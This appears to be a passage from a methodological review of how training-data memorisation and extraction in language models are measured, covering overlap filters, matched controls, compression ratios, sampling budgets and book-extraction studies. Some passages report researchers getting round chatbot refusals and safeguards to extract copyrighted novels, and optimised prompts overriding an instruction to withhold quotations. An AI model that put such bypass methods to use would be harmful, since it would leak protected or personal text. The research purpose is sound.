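Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain reported leaks of personal data better than memorisation does. Their best evidence is that the models recovered addresses that were not in the training data about as often as training addresses with similar overlap (the next section covers such controls). The conclusion looks sound for the typical recovery in these models, but it is harder to accept as a general claim about personal data.

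A high overlap doesn't rule out memorisation. A model may have seen tova.brenwick@gmail.com hundreds of times and also be able to guess it from the name. The filter discards overdetermined cases like this one, so a low hit rate on the remaining addresses shows that those rarely leaked, but not how many of the discarded ones the model had memorised.

The study also compares different addresses, and those with high overlap may differ in other ways. For example, an email signature raises the overlap by putting a name next to an address, but it also makes memorisation more likely by repeating the address in every message. A more informative test would keep the address the same, delete the name from the preceding text and run the model again. If the address still appears, the name was not necessary.

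A few recoveries had too little overlap to explain them. For the largest model, these include an email address in the Belarusian data with an overlap of 0 and a phone number in the English data with an overlap of 0.20. They are too few to change the averages, but they are the first cases to check for memorised personal data.

Makhlouf and colleagues' results are a more serious challenge. They prompted GPT-J-6B with only an email header whose "From", "To" and "Subject" fields were empty. In 5,000 attempts, it produced an average of 374 different real addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. Prefixes from real emails produced 413, so supplying genuine text made little difference. Some of the 374 may be guesses, because a model that has learned the pattern first.last@enron.com could produce a real employee's address by combining common names. But across all their runs, Makhlouf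 and colleagues recovered only 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the training data (0.2%), compared with 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (26.9%). People with frequently repeated addresses may also have names that are easier to guess, but memorisation is the more natural explanation for most of that difference.

Luo and colleagues ran their own tests on the same model and corpus. Given real preceding text, the model recovered 333 addresses. Their overlap averaged 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the rest, a gap about half the size of the one in their main study. Both sets of results make sense if models memorise few of the addresses they see but a substantial share of those repeated dozens of times. If so, an average over all addresses is a poor guide to the risk for someone whose signature appears in thousands of messages.

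Model size also affects how much leaks. Makhlouf and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, and one with 1.4 billion parameters leaked about 40 times as many real addresses as one with 160 million. Both studies used small, old models with only pretraining, so we can't infer from either how much personal data a current chatbot has memorised.

### Text that is easy to guess without a cue

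Some phrases are likely to follow almost any prompt. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The prompt and the name share no run longer than one letter, so the overlap is only 1/7, yet the completion is poor evidence that the model memorised a particular sentence.

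Their test compares the target's probability after its real prefix with its average probability after thousands of prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The target counts as memorised only if the first probability is high enough to matter and much higher than the second. With the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences that a standard extraction test would label as memorised failed this test. To check the method, they retrained a small model without each of 50 sequences in turn, and the resulting measure of memorisation had a correlation of 0.71 with the one from their test. That is high enough for ranking sequences, but not for deciding whether a particular sequence was memorised.

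This test can count an address as memorised when the model built it from the name in the prompt. Suppose a model gives Tova Brenwick's Gmail address a probability of 0.02 after her name and one in a billion after a random prefix. The ratio is 20 million, so the address would count as memorised even if the model had only joined her name to a popular domain. The overlap of 0.94 would expose this error, while the random prefixes would expose "John Doe", which the overlap measure misses. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities should use both.

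### Prompts that share little text with the target

If supplied text were the main reason that models reproduce training data, prompts with less of it should work less well. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *ALPACA AGAINST VICUNA*, found the opposite for longer passages. They had one language model write prompts for another and scored each prompt like this:

score = α × overlap(output, target) − (1 − α) × overlap(prompt, target)

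The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the best prompt would be an instruction to repeat the target, followed by the target. "Overlap" means the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. This makes it less strict than Luo and colleagues' measure. The attacking model wrote 24 versions of a prompt, kept the best one and repeated this for three rounds.

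The resulting prompts drew out 23.7% more overlap with the training data than prefixes did, in relative terms, or about 5 percentage points on average. On passages from books, for example, the score of the chat model Tulu rose from 0.172 to 0.233, while the prompts' own overlap with the target fell from 0.093 to 0.079. Chat models often don't continue a bare prefix, so a test that uses only prefixes can underestimate what they have memorised.

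However, a prompt can give substantial help even when it shares few words with the target. GPT-4 wrote the starting prompts after reading the whole passage, including the part the model was supposed to produce. One of the final prompts Kassem and colleagues print asks how to implement a particular class in Apache Hive and names five other components involved. Its overlap with the target is only 0.075, but a programmer who knew Hive could write a fair part of the file from those names. The model's output scored 0.490. Starting prompts based on the prefix alone worked about as well overall, so this help probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

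Common text also inflates some scores. A prompt asking for a Microsoft copyright notice with the Apache licence produced an output that scored 0.938, but that wording appears at the top of many source files. The method scored 23.3 out of 100 on books in the training data and 16.7 on books outside it, so most of the score doesn't depend on having trained on the book.

These findings are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues on personal data. A score of 0.233 means a model reproduced less than a quarter of a passage, in order but with gaps, whereas an email address is useless unless every character is right. Long passages also need much less help in proportion to their length. In the *Harry Potter* case, the overlap is practically zero, so no reasonable threshold would exclude the result.

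### Common scoring errors

- **Scoring the prompt.** The program searches the whole transcript, or a judge reads a prefill and its continuation as one answer.
- **Counting by format.** A string looks like a phone number or a working command, but nobody has checked that it is real or correct.
- **Counting repeats.** One address in 20 outputs is one leaked address, though the 20 appearances may matter for estimating how often it leaks.
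- **Reading low overlap as no help.** Paraphrases, reordered names and descriptions of the answer can all get low scores.
- **Reading high overlap as no memorisation.** The evaluator should remove the cue and run the same item again before ruling memorisation out.
- **Hiding the exclusions.** If 400 of 1,000 items have high overlap and the model recovers 10 of the other 600, the rate is 1.7% of the items kept and 1% of all items. The report should give all three counts.

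## Comparing with text the model never saw

A model can reproduce a training text without having memorised it, and an overlap filter doesn't catch this when the text is easy to guess. A more direct check is a matched comparison, in which the evaluator runs the same procedure on similar texts that the model cannot have seen.

### Prompts that can elicit any text

The simplest case is a "Repeat after me" prompt, which already contains the whole text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and of 3,000 entries from after its training cutoff. It repeated 70.1% of the training texts exactly, and 70.6% of the others. An evaluator who tested only the training texts could have reported an extraction rate of 70%.

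That test satisfies some published definitions of extraction, though nobody would run it seriously. Cooper and colleagues recount that the first paper on extraction from large language models, from 2021, counted a text as extractable if any prefix made the model produce it. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that asking the model to repeat a sentence would qualify, and they avoided the problem by using only short prefixes.

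Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, built a limit on length into the definition itself. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ratio = tokens in the target / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly

A training text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A "Repeat after me" prompt fails this test because it contains the whole target plus an instruction, so it is longer than the target. The prompt doesn't have to make sense to a person. A search program starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the target more probable. If the model then produces the target, the program tries again with one token fewer. Otherwise, it tries again with five more. The program may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the one it finds.

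This method can uncover text that a model is withholding. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request for one, but a few optimised tokens still produced the same quotation as before. They also checked for false alarms, using 100 strings of random tokens and news sentences published after the models' training cutoff. The program never found a prompt shorter than the target in either set. However, they ran these checks only on the Pythia family of models, and neither random tokens nor news sentences are much like famous quotations.

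Cooper and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 13B with two quotations from athletes. For the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", it found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token target, a ratio of 1.21. The other quotation came from the basketball player Jalen Brunson, who said during the 2026 NBA Finals that you're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario but then have to do something about it. The search found a 22-token prompt for this 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05, so the remark counts as "memorised" under the definition even though Brunson made it long after the model's cutoff.

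The result depends on a change to the original definition, which requires the model to produce the target when it always picks its most likely token. In 11 of 16 runs, the published program reported a success but the model did not produce the target, so Cooper and colleagues instead required an average probability (geometric mean) of at least 0.9 per token. A 23-token remark can meet that threshold with a total probability of only 0.9²³, or about 9%. Brunson's prompt also contains "allowed", "worst", "possible" and "scenario". If each reused token added one to the prompt's length, a single one would lower the ratio to 1 and the remark would no longer count.

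Gretzky's prompt reuses none of the target's main words, so a penalty for overlap would leave its ratio at 1.21. The model may well have memorised such a famous line, but a ratio of 1.21 is evidence of that only if unseen quotations of the same kind rarely reach it. Checking this would take many more than one unseen quotation.

### A test with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test, called a conformal test. It works with any extraction procedure that gives each text a score, such as the probability of a suffix after its prefix. The steps are:

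1. Choose the candidates. These are the texts under test, which the evaluator knows or suspects were in the training data.
2. Collect the controls. These are texts the model can't have seen, matched to the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are. For Wikipedia entries from before the cutoff, suitable controls are Wikipedia entries from after it.
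3. Fix the procedure before looking at any scores. This covers the model, the prompts, the sampling settings, the score and the acceptable false-positive rate, meaning how often the test may call an unseen text memorised.
4. Score the candidates and the controls in exactly the same way.
5. Calculate a p-value for each candidate:

   p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

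6. Claim that the model memorised the candidate if p is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate. Otherwise, make no claim.

Suppose an evaluator has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. The denominator is 1,000, so p is 0.01 or less only if at most nine controls score at least as high as the candidate. The candidate therefore has to exceed the tenth-highest control score, since a tie with it gives a p of 11/1,000, which is just too high. If three controls match or beat the candidate, p is 4/1,000, or 0.004, and the evaluator claims memorisation. If 40 do, p is 0.041 and the evaluator makes no claim.

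If the candidate is an unseen text that the evaluator picked in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only the top ten places lead to a claim, so the false-positive rate is 10/1,000. Ties can only make the test stricter. The scores don't need to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

The 1% rate is an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. If the draws are independent, the true rate for one particular set of 999 will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and more controls would narrow that range. The lowest possible p-value with 999 controls is 0.001, so the evaluator would also need more controls to test at a rate below 0.1%.

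The rate also applies to each candidate separately. If an evaluator tested 5,000 texts at 1% and the model had seen none of them, the evaluator would falsely claim that it had seen about 50. With 999 controls, the evaluator could test each candidate at 0.1%, which would keep the chance of even one false claim below 5% for at most 50 candidates.

With a "repeat after me" prompt, the controls score as high as the candidates, which raises the threshold so that no candidate exceeds it. The same happens with leading prompts and stock phrases, so none of these cases needs a special rule. The evaluator doesn't have to work out why a text was easy to produce, provided that the controls were easy for the same reason.

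### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has only been pretrained. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023 that were in its training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and always picked its most likely next token. Its output had to match the following 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

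| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can support. Adding one to the number of controls the model reproduced and dividing the sum by 5,001 gives this rate. For 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, so the floor is 0.04%. Even that is probably too high, because the control contained text from before the cutoff.

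An evaluator who tested only training passages would attribute the full 7.54% to memorisation, though the model reproduced unseen passages about a quarter as often. Comparing the two rates doesn't identify which of the 377 reproduced training passages were guesses. Some may have been both easy to guess and memorised, so the difference of 5.7 percentage points is a cautious estimate of memorisation.

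An exact match either happens or doesn't, so there is no threshold to adjust. Cooper and colleagues instead used the probability of each suffix, and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1% for both 10-token and 50-token suffixes. To count as memorised, a 10-token suffix then needed a probability above 0.95, because so many unseen suffixes of that length were nearly certain. A 50-token suffix needed only about 9 in a million. After subtracting the 0.1%, they found memorisation in 1.06% of training passages with the short suffix and 2.64% with the long one. The long suffix is better evidence of memorisation, even though it is reproduced exactly less often, because an unseen passage of 50 tokens hardly ever reaches even a small probability.

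A dispute over copyrighted books shows why this comparison matters. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, instead counted any run of five words that a model's output shared with a book. It reported that models such as GPT-4o, after further training on other books, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book's words. For each excerpt, the model received a detailed plot summary and wrote 100 versions, so the total output was roughly 100 times the book's length.

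In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that many five-word matches could be common phrases or could come from words in the summary. The researchers removed five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt, but a model can also rebuild a phrase from words scattered across a summary. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, at hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. The objection doesn't prove the 85–90% wrong, but without a control nobody can tell how much of it is memorisation. The missing control is a book published after the models' training cutoff, tested with the same kind of summaries and the same 100 attempts per excerpt.

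### Four books and their controls

Copyright cases usually concern one particular book, so Cooper and colleagues paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. In two pairs, both books belong to the same series. The researchers divided each book into heavily overlapping passages and calculated the model's probability of producing each 50-token suffix after its 50-token prefix. They used the highest probability in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the earlier one. Coverage is the share of the earlier book's characters that fall within at least one suffix above that threshold.

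| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none |

Even a probability as low as 10⁻²¹ can be evidence of memorisation, because over 50 tokens it corresponds to an average of about 38% per token. No passage of the author's own new prose in *The Secret of Secrets*, which the model never saw, had a higher probability. If a passage from *The Da Vinci Code* does, the model finds it more predictable than any of that unseen prose. Many such passages would still take an impossible number of attempts to extract, so they count as memorised but not as practically extractable.

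Most of the coverage comes from passages well above the threshold. When Cooper and colleagues required a probability 100,000 times higher, the first three books still had coverage of 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

*Killer Instinct* came from the same collection of training books as the others, but its scores were practically indistinguishable from those of its control, and only one suffix exceeded the threshold. Proof that a developer trained on a book therefore doesn't establish that the model memorised it.

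The book thresholds have a weaker basis than the Wikipedia ones. Each is the highest score found in a single control book, so it has no false-positive rate, and another control might have contained a more predictable page. Cooper and colleagues partly address this by also applying the strictest of the four thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to every book. A threshold set for one model also can't be used for another. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it was 10⁻²⁴ with the 70-billion-parameter model but 10⁻³⁶ with the 8-billion-parameter version.

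*Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen, and leaving those lines in would have made the threshold far too high. The researchers used Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring control passages, checked each one by hand and removed those that came from earlier works. Each removal can lower the threshold and increase the coverage, so an evaluator who does this should publish the removed passages. The researchers didn't remove quotations that appear in the training books, so the coverage may include memorised passages by other writers. That is reasonable for measuring what the model has memorised, but a copyright dispute would require separating out those passages.

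### Models trained with and without a text

Instead of matching texts, researchers can compare models trained with and without the same text, as in the two rows of the earlier two-by-two table. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text *x* as

mem(*x*) = expected score on *x* of models trained with *x* − expected score on *x* of models trained without *x*

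The score is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly given all the preceding tokens. If models trained with a document get 80% of its tokens right on average and models trained without it get 35%, the document's counterfactual memorisation is 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three collections of text, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the researchers could estimate every document's score from the same 400 models. Comparing two models that differ only in one document would require training a new pair for every document, and randomness in training can outweigh the effect of a single document.

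Unusual texts, such as a news report in capital letters (0.65), scored highest. Web pages generated from a template for stock-market options scored about 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), because a model trained without one copy had usually been trained on another. A famous sentence that appears on thousands of websites could therefore score close to zero even though every model can reproduce it. The measure shows how much one document contributed, not whether the model has memorised the words. To test for memorisation, an evaluator would have to remove all the copies together.

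The 400 models had about 112 million parameters each, and Llama 3.1 70B is about 600 times as large. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the method impractical for legal use because of the cost of retraining. The small models also went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models. Repetition increases memorisation, so their scores are a poor guide to how much a large model memorises. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the cost by fitting several experiments on training data into one pretraining run, but that run is still necessary.

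### Completing text after its removal from training

Whether removing a text from the training data is a decisive test depends on what counts as the text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on web pages and gave it the first 25 tokens of every document. In 151,598 cases, it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences.

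The researchers searched the original data for altered copies of a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. They then tried stricter filters. The strictest removed any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, and the share of completed sequences fell to about 1%. Many of the remaining sequences followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. When *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the exact-removal experiment with another model, many of the memorised sequences it started from were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

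Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text is, for practical purposes, a training text. On this view, a model that completes a deleted sequence after seeing a slightly different copy has memorised it, so the result doesn't undermine using extraction as evidence. This seems right about the 40%, and Liu and colleagues largely agree on the facts. Their main conclusion is that exact overlap is a bad definition of being "in the training data", and they too report that most of the text models complete was in the training data. Matched controls would also deal with the counting patterns, because a model can continue an unseen list of Roman numerals as well as one it has seen.

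A second experiment is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in every copy with random ones. After a little further training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word. None of the copies would count as a near-duplicate under a tolerance of, say, five changed tokens, so by that definition the model had never seen the text, even though it had clearly learned it in training.

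Ordinary training data are unlikely to contain such a set of copies by accident, but excerpts and bad transcriptions can have a similar, smaller effect. An evaluator who picks controls by searching the training data should therefore look for altered and partial copies as well as exact ones. Texts first written after the training cutoff are safer controls.

### Imperfect controls and texts that fail the test

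Imperfect controls can bias the test in either direction. If they are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag too many texts as memorised. This could happen with recent controls that mention people and events new to the model. If some of the controls were in the training data, the threshold will usually be too high and the test will miss memorised texts. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. With the false-positive rate at its minimum of 0.02%, removing those 12 raised the estimated rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06%.

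Sometimes no close match exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an evaluator would have to compare the existing ones with recent mysteries by other writers, or with recent English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues consider this acceptable if the report describes the controls. The claim is then weaker, because the model may predict a story well from having been trained on Doyle's other stories.

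A text that fails the test may still be memorised, because the test only limits how often memorisation is claimed falsely. A different prompt or score might detect it. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined a Llama 2 chatbot that other researchers had trained to forget *Harry Potter*. It seemed to have forgotten the answers to questions about the books, but it answered correctly when asked the same questions in Russian. They also trained a small model on invented author profiles and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of the second training, it couldn't complete any of the answers about those profiles exactly, but a considerable share of the answers still had a compression ratio above 1.

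The compression result can't show how much the small model still remembered without its own control, a model that never saw the profiles. But the failed completions are not evidence that the small model had forgotten everything. If a text fails the test, the evaluator should report that this procedure found no evidence of memorisation, and list the prompts, sampling settings and score.

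## Varying the prefix length and the number of attempts

A test that uses one prefix length and one attempt per text can miss much of what a model has memorised, and it doesn't show how much help the model needed. Evaluators can learn more by varying the amount of help and measuring the output at each level. They can supply more tokens of the target, allow more attempts or train the model further, although extra attempts and training don't put any of the target into the prompt.

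### Longer prefixes

In their study of books and open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. Extractable suffixes covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. An evaluator who used only the standard 50 tokens would have missed most of the text that the model can reproduce.

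A longer prefix can make any text easier to continue, because it reveals more about the characters, the subject and the style. The controls therefore need to be tested at the same prefix lengths as the other texts. One control was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after the model's training cutoff. Apart from the copyright notice, its coverage was 0% at every prefix length. No suffix in the novel's prose reached a probability of even 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold. Extra context alone evidently doesn't make unseen prose extractable, so the rise for *Beloved* is good evidence of memorisation.

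Long stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* remained unextractable at every prefix length. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4 on the book. Its developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and longer prefixes extracted only famous quotations that it had very likely seen elsewhere, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

To draw such a curve, an evaluator should keep the suffix the same and lengthen the prefix by starting it earlier in the text. If the suffix also changes, the effect of an easier suffix could be mistaken for the effect of a longer prefix.

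### A document before the prefix

Chatbots that look up documents put other text in front of the user's words. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this affects extraction, using 50,000 passages drawn at random from a public collection of web text. The researchers tested three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens and a 32-token suffix. They presented each prefix alone, after the most closely related of 67,655 documents, and after the least related one. They counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million.

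The table gives the number of passages, out of 50,000, that passed this threshold in at least one of the three conditions.

| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 318 | 593 | 858 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 131 | 390 | 645 |
| Falcon 7B | 69 | 321 | 617 |

The largest group of passages was extractable in all three conditions, and this group grew as the prefix got longer. Nearly all the passages that changed status had probabilities close to the threshold. Adding a document pushed passages below the threshold more often than above it, but some passages were extractable only when a document came before the prefix, so a test of bare prefixes would have missed them.

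The content of the document mattered most when the prefix was short. With a 32-token prefix, switching from the unrelated document to the related one cut the median passage's probability in Llama 3 to about 29% of its former level, but with 128 tokens the median probability hardly changed. Putting the prefix inside a chat template, so that the model had to answer it as a user's message, also substantially lowered the measured memorisation in all three models.

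As expected, changes cluster near the threshold, because a small shift in probability can only move a passage across it if the passage is already close. Satvaty and colleagues found the same pattern at thresholds spanning five orders of magnitude, so it doesn't depend on the one they chose. The counts in the table are less reliable, because the study had no unseen passages to show how often predictable text passes the threshold. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, a 50-token suffix needed a probability about 80 times higher to count as memorised. Some of the passages counted here were probably just predictable, but the Wikipedia test doesn't show how many, because it used a different model and text.

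### Repeated attempts

A probability of one in nine million matters only if somebody might make millions of attempts. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes this as a measure of what a regular user could extract with *n* queries. To find the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success *q*, one rearranges the formula, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does:

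*n* ≥ log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.001, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 2,995 attempts. For any small *p*, the number needed is close to 3/*p*.

An evaluator who has the target text and access to the model's probabilities doesn't need to make the attempts. Running the model once over the text gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives *p*. Cooper and colleagues used this method to calculate coverage at several minimum probabilities, always with 50-token prefixes. The second column below shows the number of attempts that corresponds to each minimum.

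| Minimum probability | Attempts for a 95% chance | *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 43.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 29 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 299 | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.4% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 5 to 299 roughly doubles the newer model's coverage of *Harry Potter* and multiplies the older model's by almost six. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the extra attempts make almost no difference. A report that gave only the first row would make the older model look as if it contained almost none of *Harry Potter*, though a patient user could get a quarter of the book in pieces.

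Evaluators should apply the formula to each text separately, then average the results. Suppose one text has a probability of 0.002 and another a probability of 0. Applying the formula to their average, 0.001, would give a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. The true chances are 86% and 0%, which average 43%. The formula also assumes that the output can vary. If the software always picks the most likely token, a thousand attempts should all give the same output.

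### Selecting the best output

One success in 3,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Cooper and colleagues point out that a user who needed a thousand tries to get a passage would have no indication which output was the real one. An evaluator can compare every output with the book and keep the one that matches. This selection is also a form of help from the evaluator, because it uses knowledge of the target.

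Selecting one of *N* samples can raise the probability of getting the target at most *N*-fold. If each sample has probability *p* of being the target, the probability that at least one of them is the target is at most *N* × *p*, and the selected output can't be the target unless one of them is. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so selection supplies at most log₂ *N* bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 samples and about 17 for 100,000.

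This limit helps show when selection could explain a result. The most predictable unseen suffix in *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, so the chance that any of 100,000 samples would match it is below 10⁻¹⁰. Selection can't plausibly explain an exact match of that length, but it can more easily explain a match on a short phrase. Suppose a model that had never seen the book would produce a five-word stock phrase in 1% of its outputs. If the evaluator generates 100 outputs and counts a match in any of them, the phrase will count as reproduced 63% of the time.

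The limit applies to a single choice among finished outputs. Someone who picks the best of 10 continuations at each of 20 steps could raise the probability by a factor of up to 10²⁰, which is why an expert who selects an agent's steps can contribute so much.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A model can memorise much more of a book than people can practically extract, as with *The Da Vinci Code*. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues calculated how much of the novel Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce with a probability of at least 95% within a given number of attempts per passage. With 100,000 attempts, the figure was 12.3% for exact matches and 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. According to the comparison with the author's later novel, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book.

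A passage that barely passed that comparison has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce it with 95% confidence. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that both passes the comparison and can be produced in a realistic number of attempts.

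The 68.5% is the more relevant figure for whether the model contains the book. The 12.3% is closer to what a user could get, but it is still an overestimate, because the budget applies to each passage separately and the user would have to supply the 50 tokens before each one. In practice, only someone who already had much of the book could do this.

Researchers have not agreed on how many attempts are realistic. At the threshold Satvaty and colleagues use, an even chance of success takes about six million attempts, which they consider realistic for an automated attack. That is 60 times the number Cooper and colleagues chose for their example. It is best to report the whole curve across numbers of attempts, or at least several points on it.

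The number of attempts needed also depends on how the software picks tokens. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues replace random sampling with a search that keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step. With random sampling, it can take about 100,000 samples to reliably estimate how likely a model is to produce a passage with small changes. The search gives a lower bound on that probability using about as much computation as 20 samples. It also found many more extractable sequences than a test for exact matches did. A figure such as "100,000 attempts" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also names the sampling method.

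### From an opening sentence to most of a novel

The experiments described so far supplied a new piece of the book for every passage. Ahmed and colleagues supplied text from the book only once, as a prefix from its first sentence or two. Their repeated requests to continue contained no more of its text. For two of the four chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they also had to bypass safeguards.

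Outputs of this length are rarely perfect copies, so the researchers scored them by near-verbatim recall:

1. Find the runs of words that match exactly, in the same order, in the book and the output.
2. Join neighbouring runs if the gap between them is no more than two words in either text, then discard anything with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to 10 words, then discard anything with fewer than 100 matching words.
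4. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the number of words in the book.

Both joining steps also require the two gaps to be of similar length. If a model reproduces 60 words, changes two and reproduces the next 45, the passage counts as 105 words. An isolated run of 99 words is not counted. The measure misses text that appears out of order, so it probably understates how much of a book the model reproduced, but it is very unlikely to count a coincidental match.

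These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Words recovered | Longest passage, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | about 77,000 | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | about 61,000 | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | about 56,000 | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
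| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | about 3,200 | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues give a word count for GPT-4.1 that implies a book of about 80,000 words. The other three counts in that column are estimates based on that length.

The novel's first sentence has 22 words. Even if the prefix was twice that long, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned well over 1,000 words for each word supplied, and GPT-4.1 returned about 70. The ratio was far higher than either of these when Cooper and colleagues generated text with Llama 3.1 70B. Their software kept only the latest 3,000 tokens as input, so the six tokens they had typed soon dropped out.

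Selection also contributed to these percentages. Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings for each chatbot to extract as much as possible, and they mostly report the best run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tried nine combinations of two settings on this novel, and recall varied considerably between them. Choosing the best of nine runs makes the reported figure higher than a typical run would give, but it can't explain how the chatbot produced thousands of words of the novel.

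The table is also a poor guide to which model memorised the most, and the researchers warn against using their results to rank models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they gave it the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. Its 4.0% figure therefore reflects its refusals as well as how much it had memorised.

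*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, but even Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. The researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four chatbots' training cutoffs, and none of them got past the opening.

Ahmed and colleagues ran these tests in August and September 2025, and newer models have since superseded all four chatbots. The figures show what was possible then and can't be applied to current products. The 2026 studies by Satvaty and colleagues and by Cooper and colleagues don't provide figures for current products either, because they used older open-weight models, for which researchers know at least some of the training data and can calculate the probability of any text.

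### Further training as help

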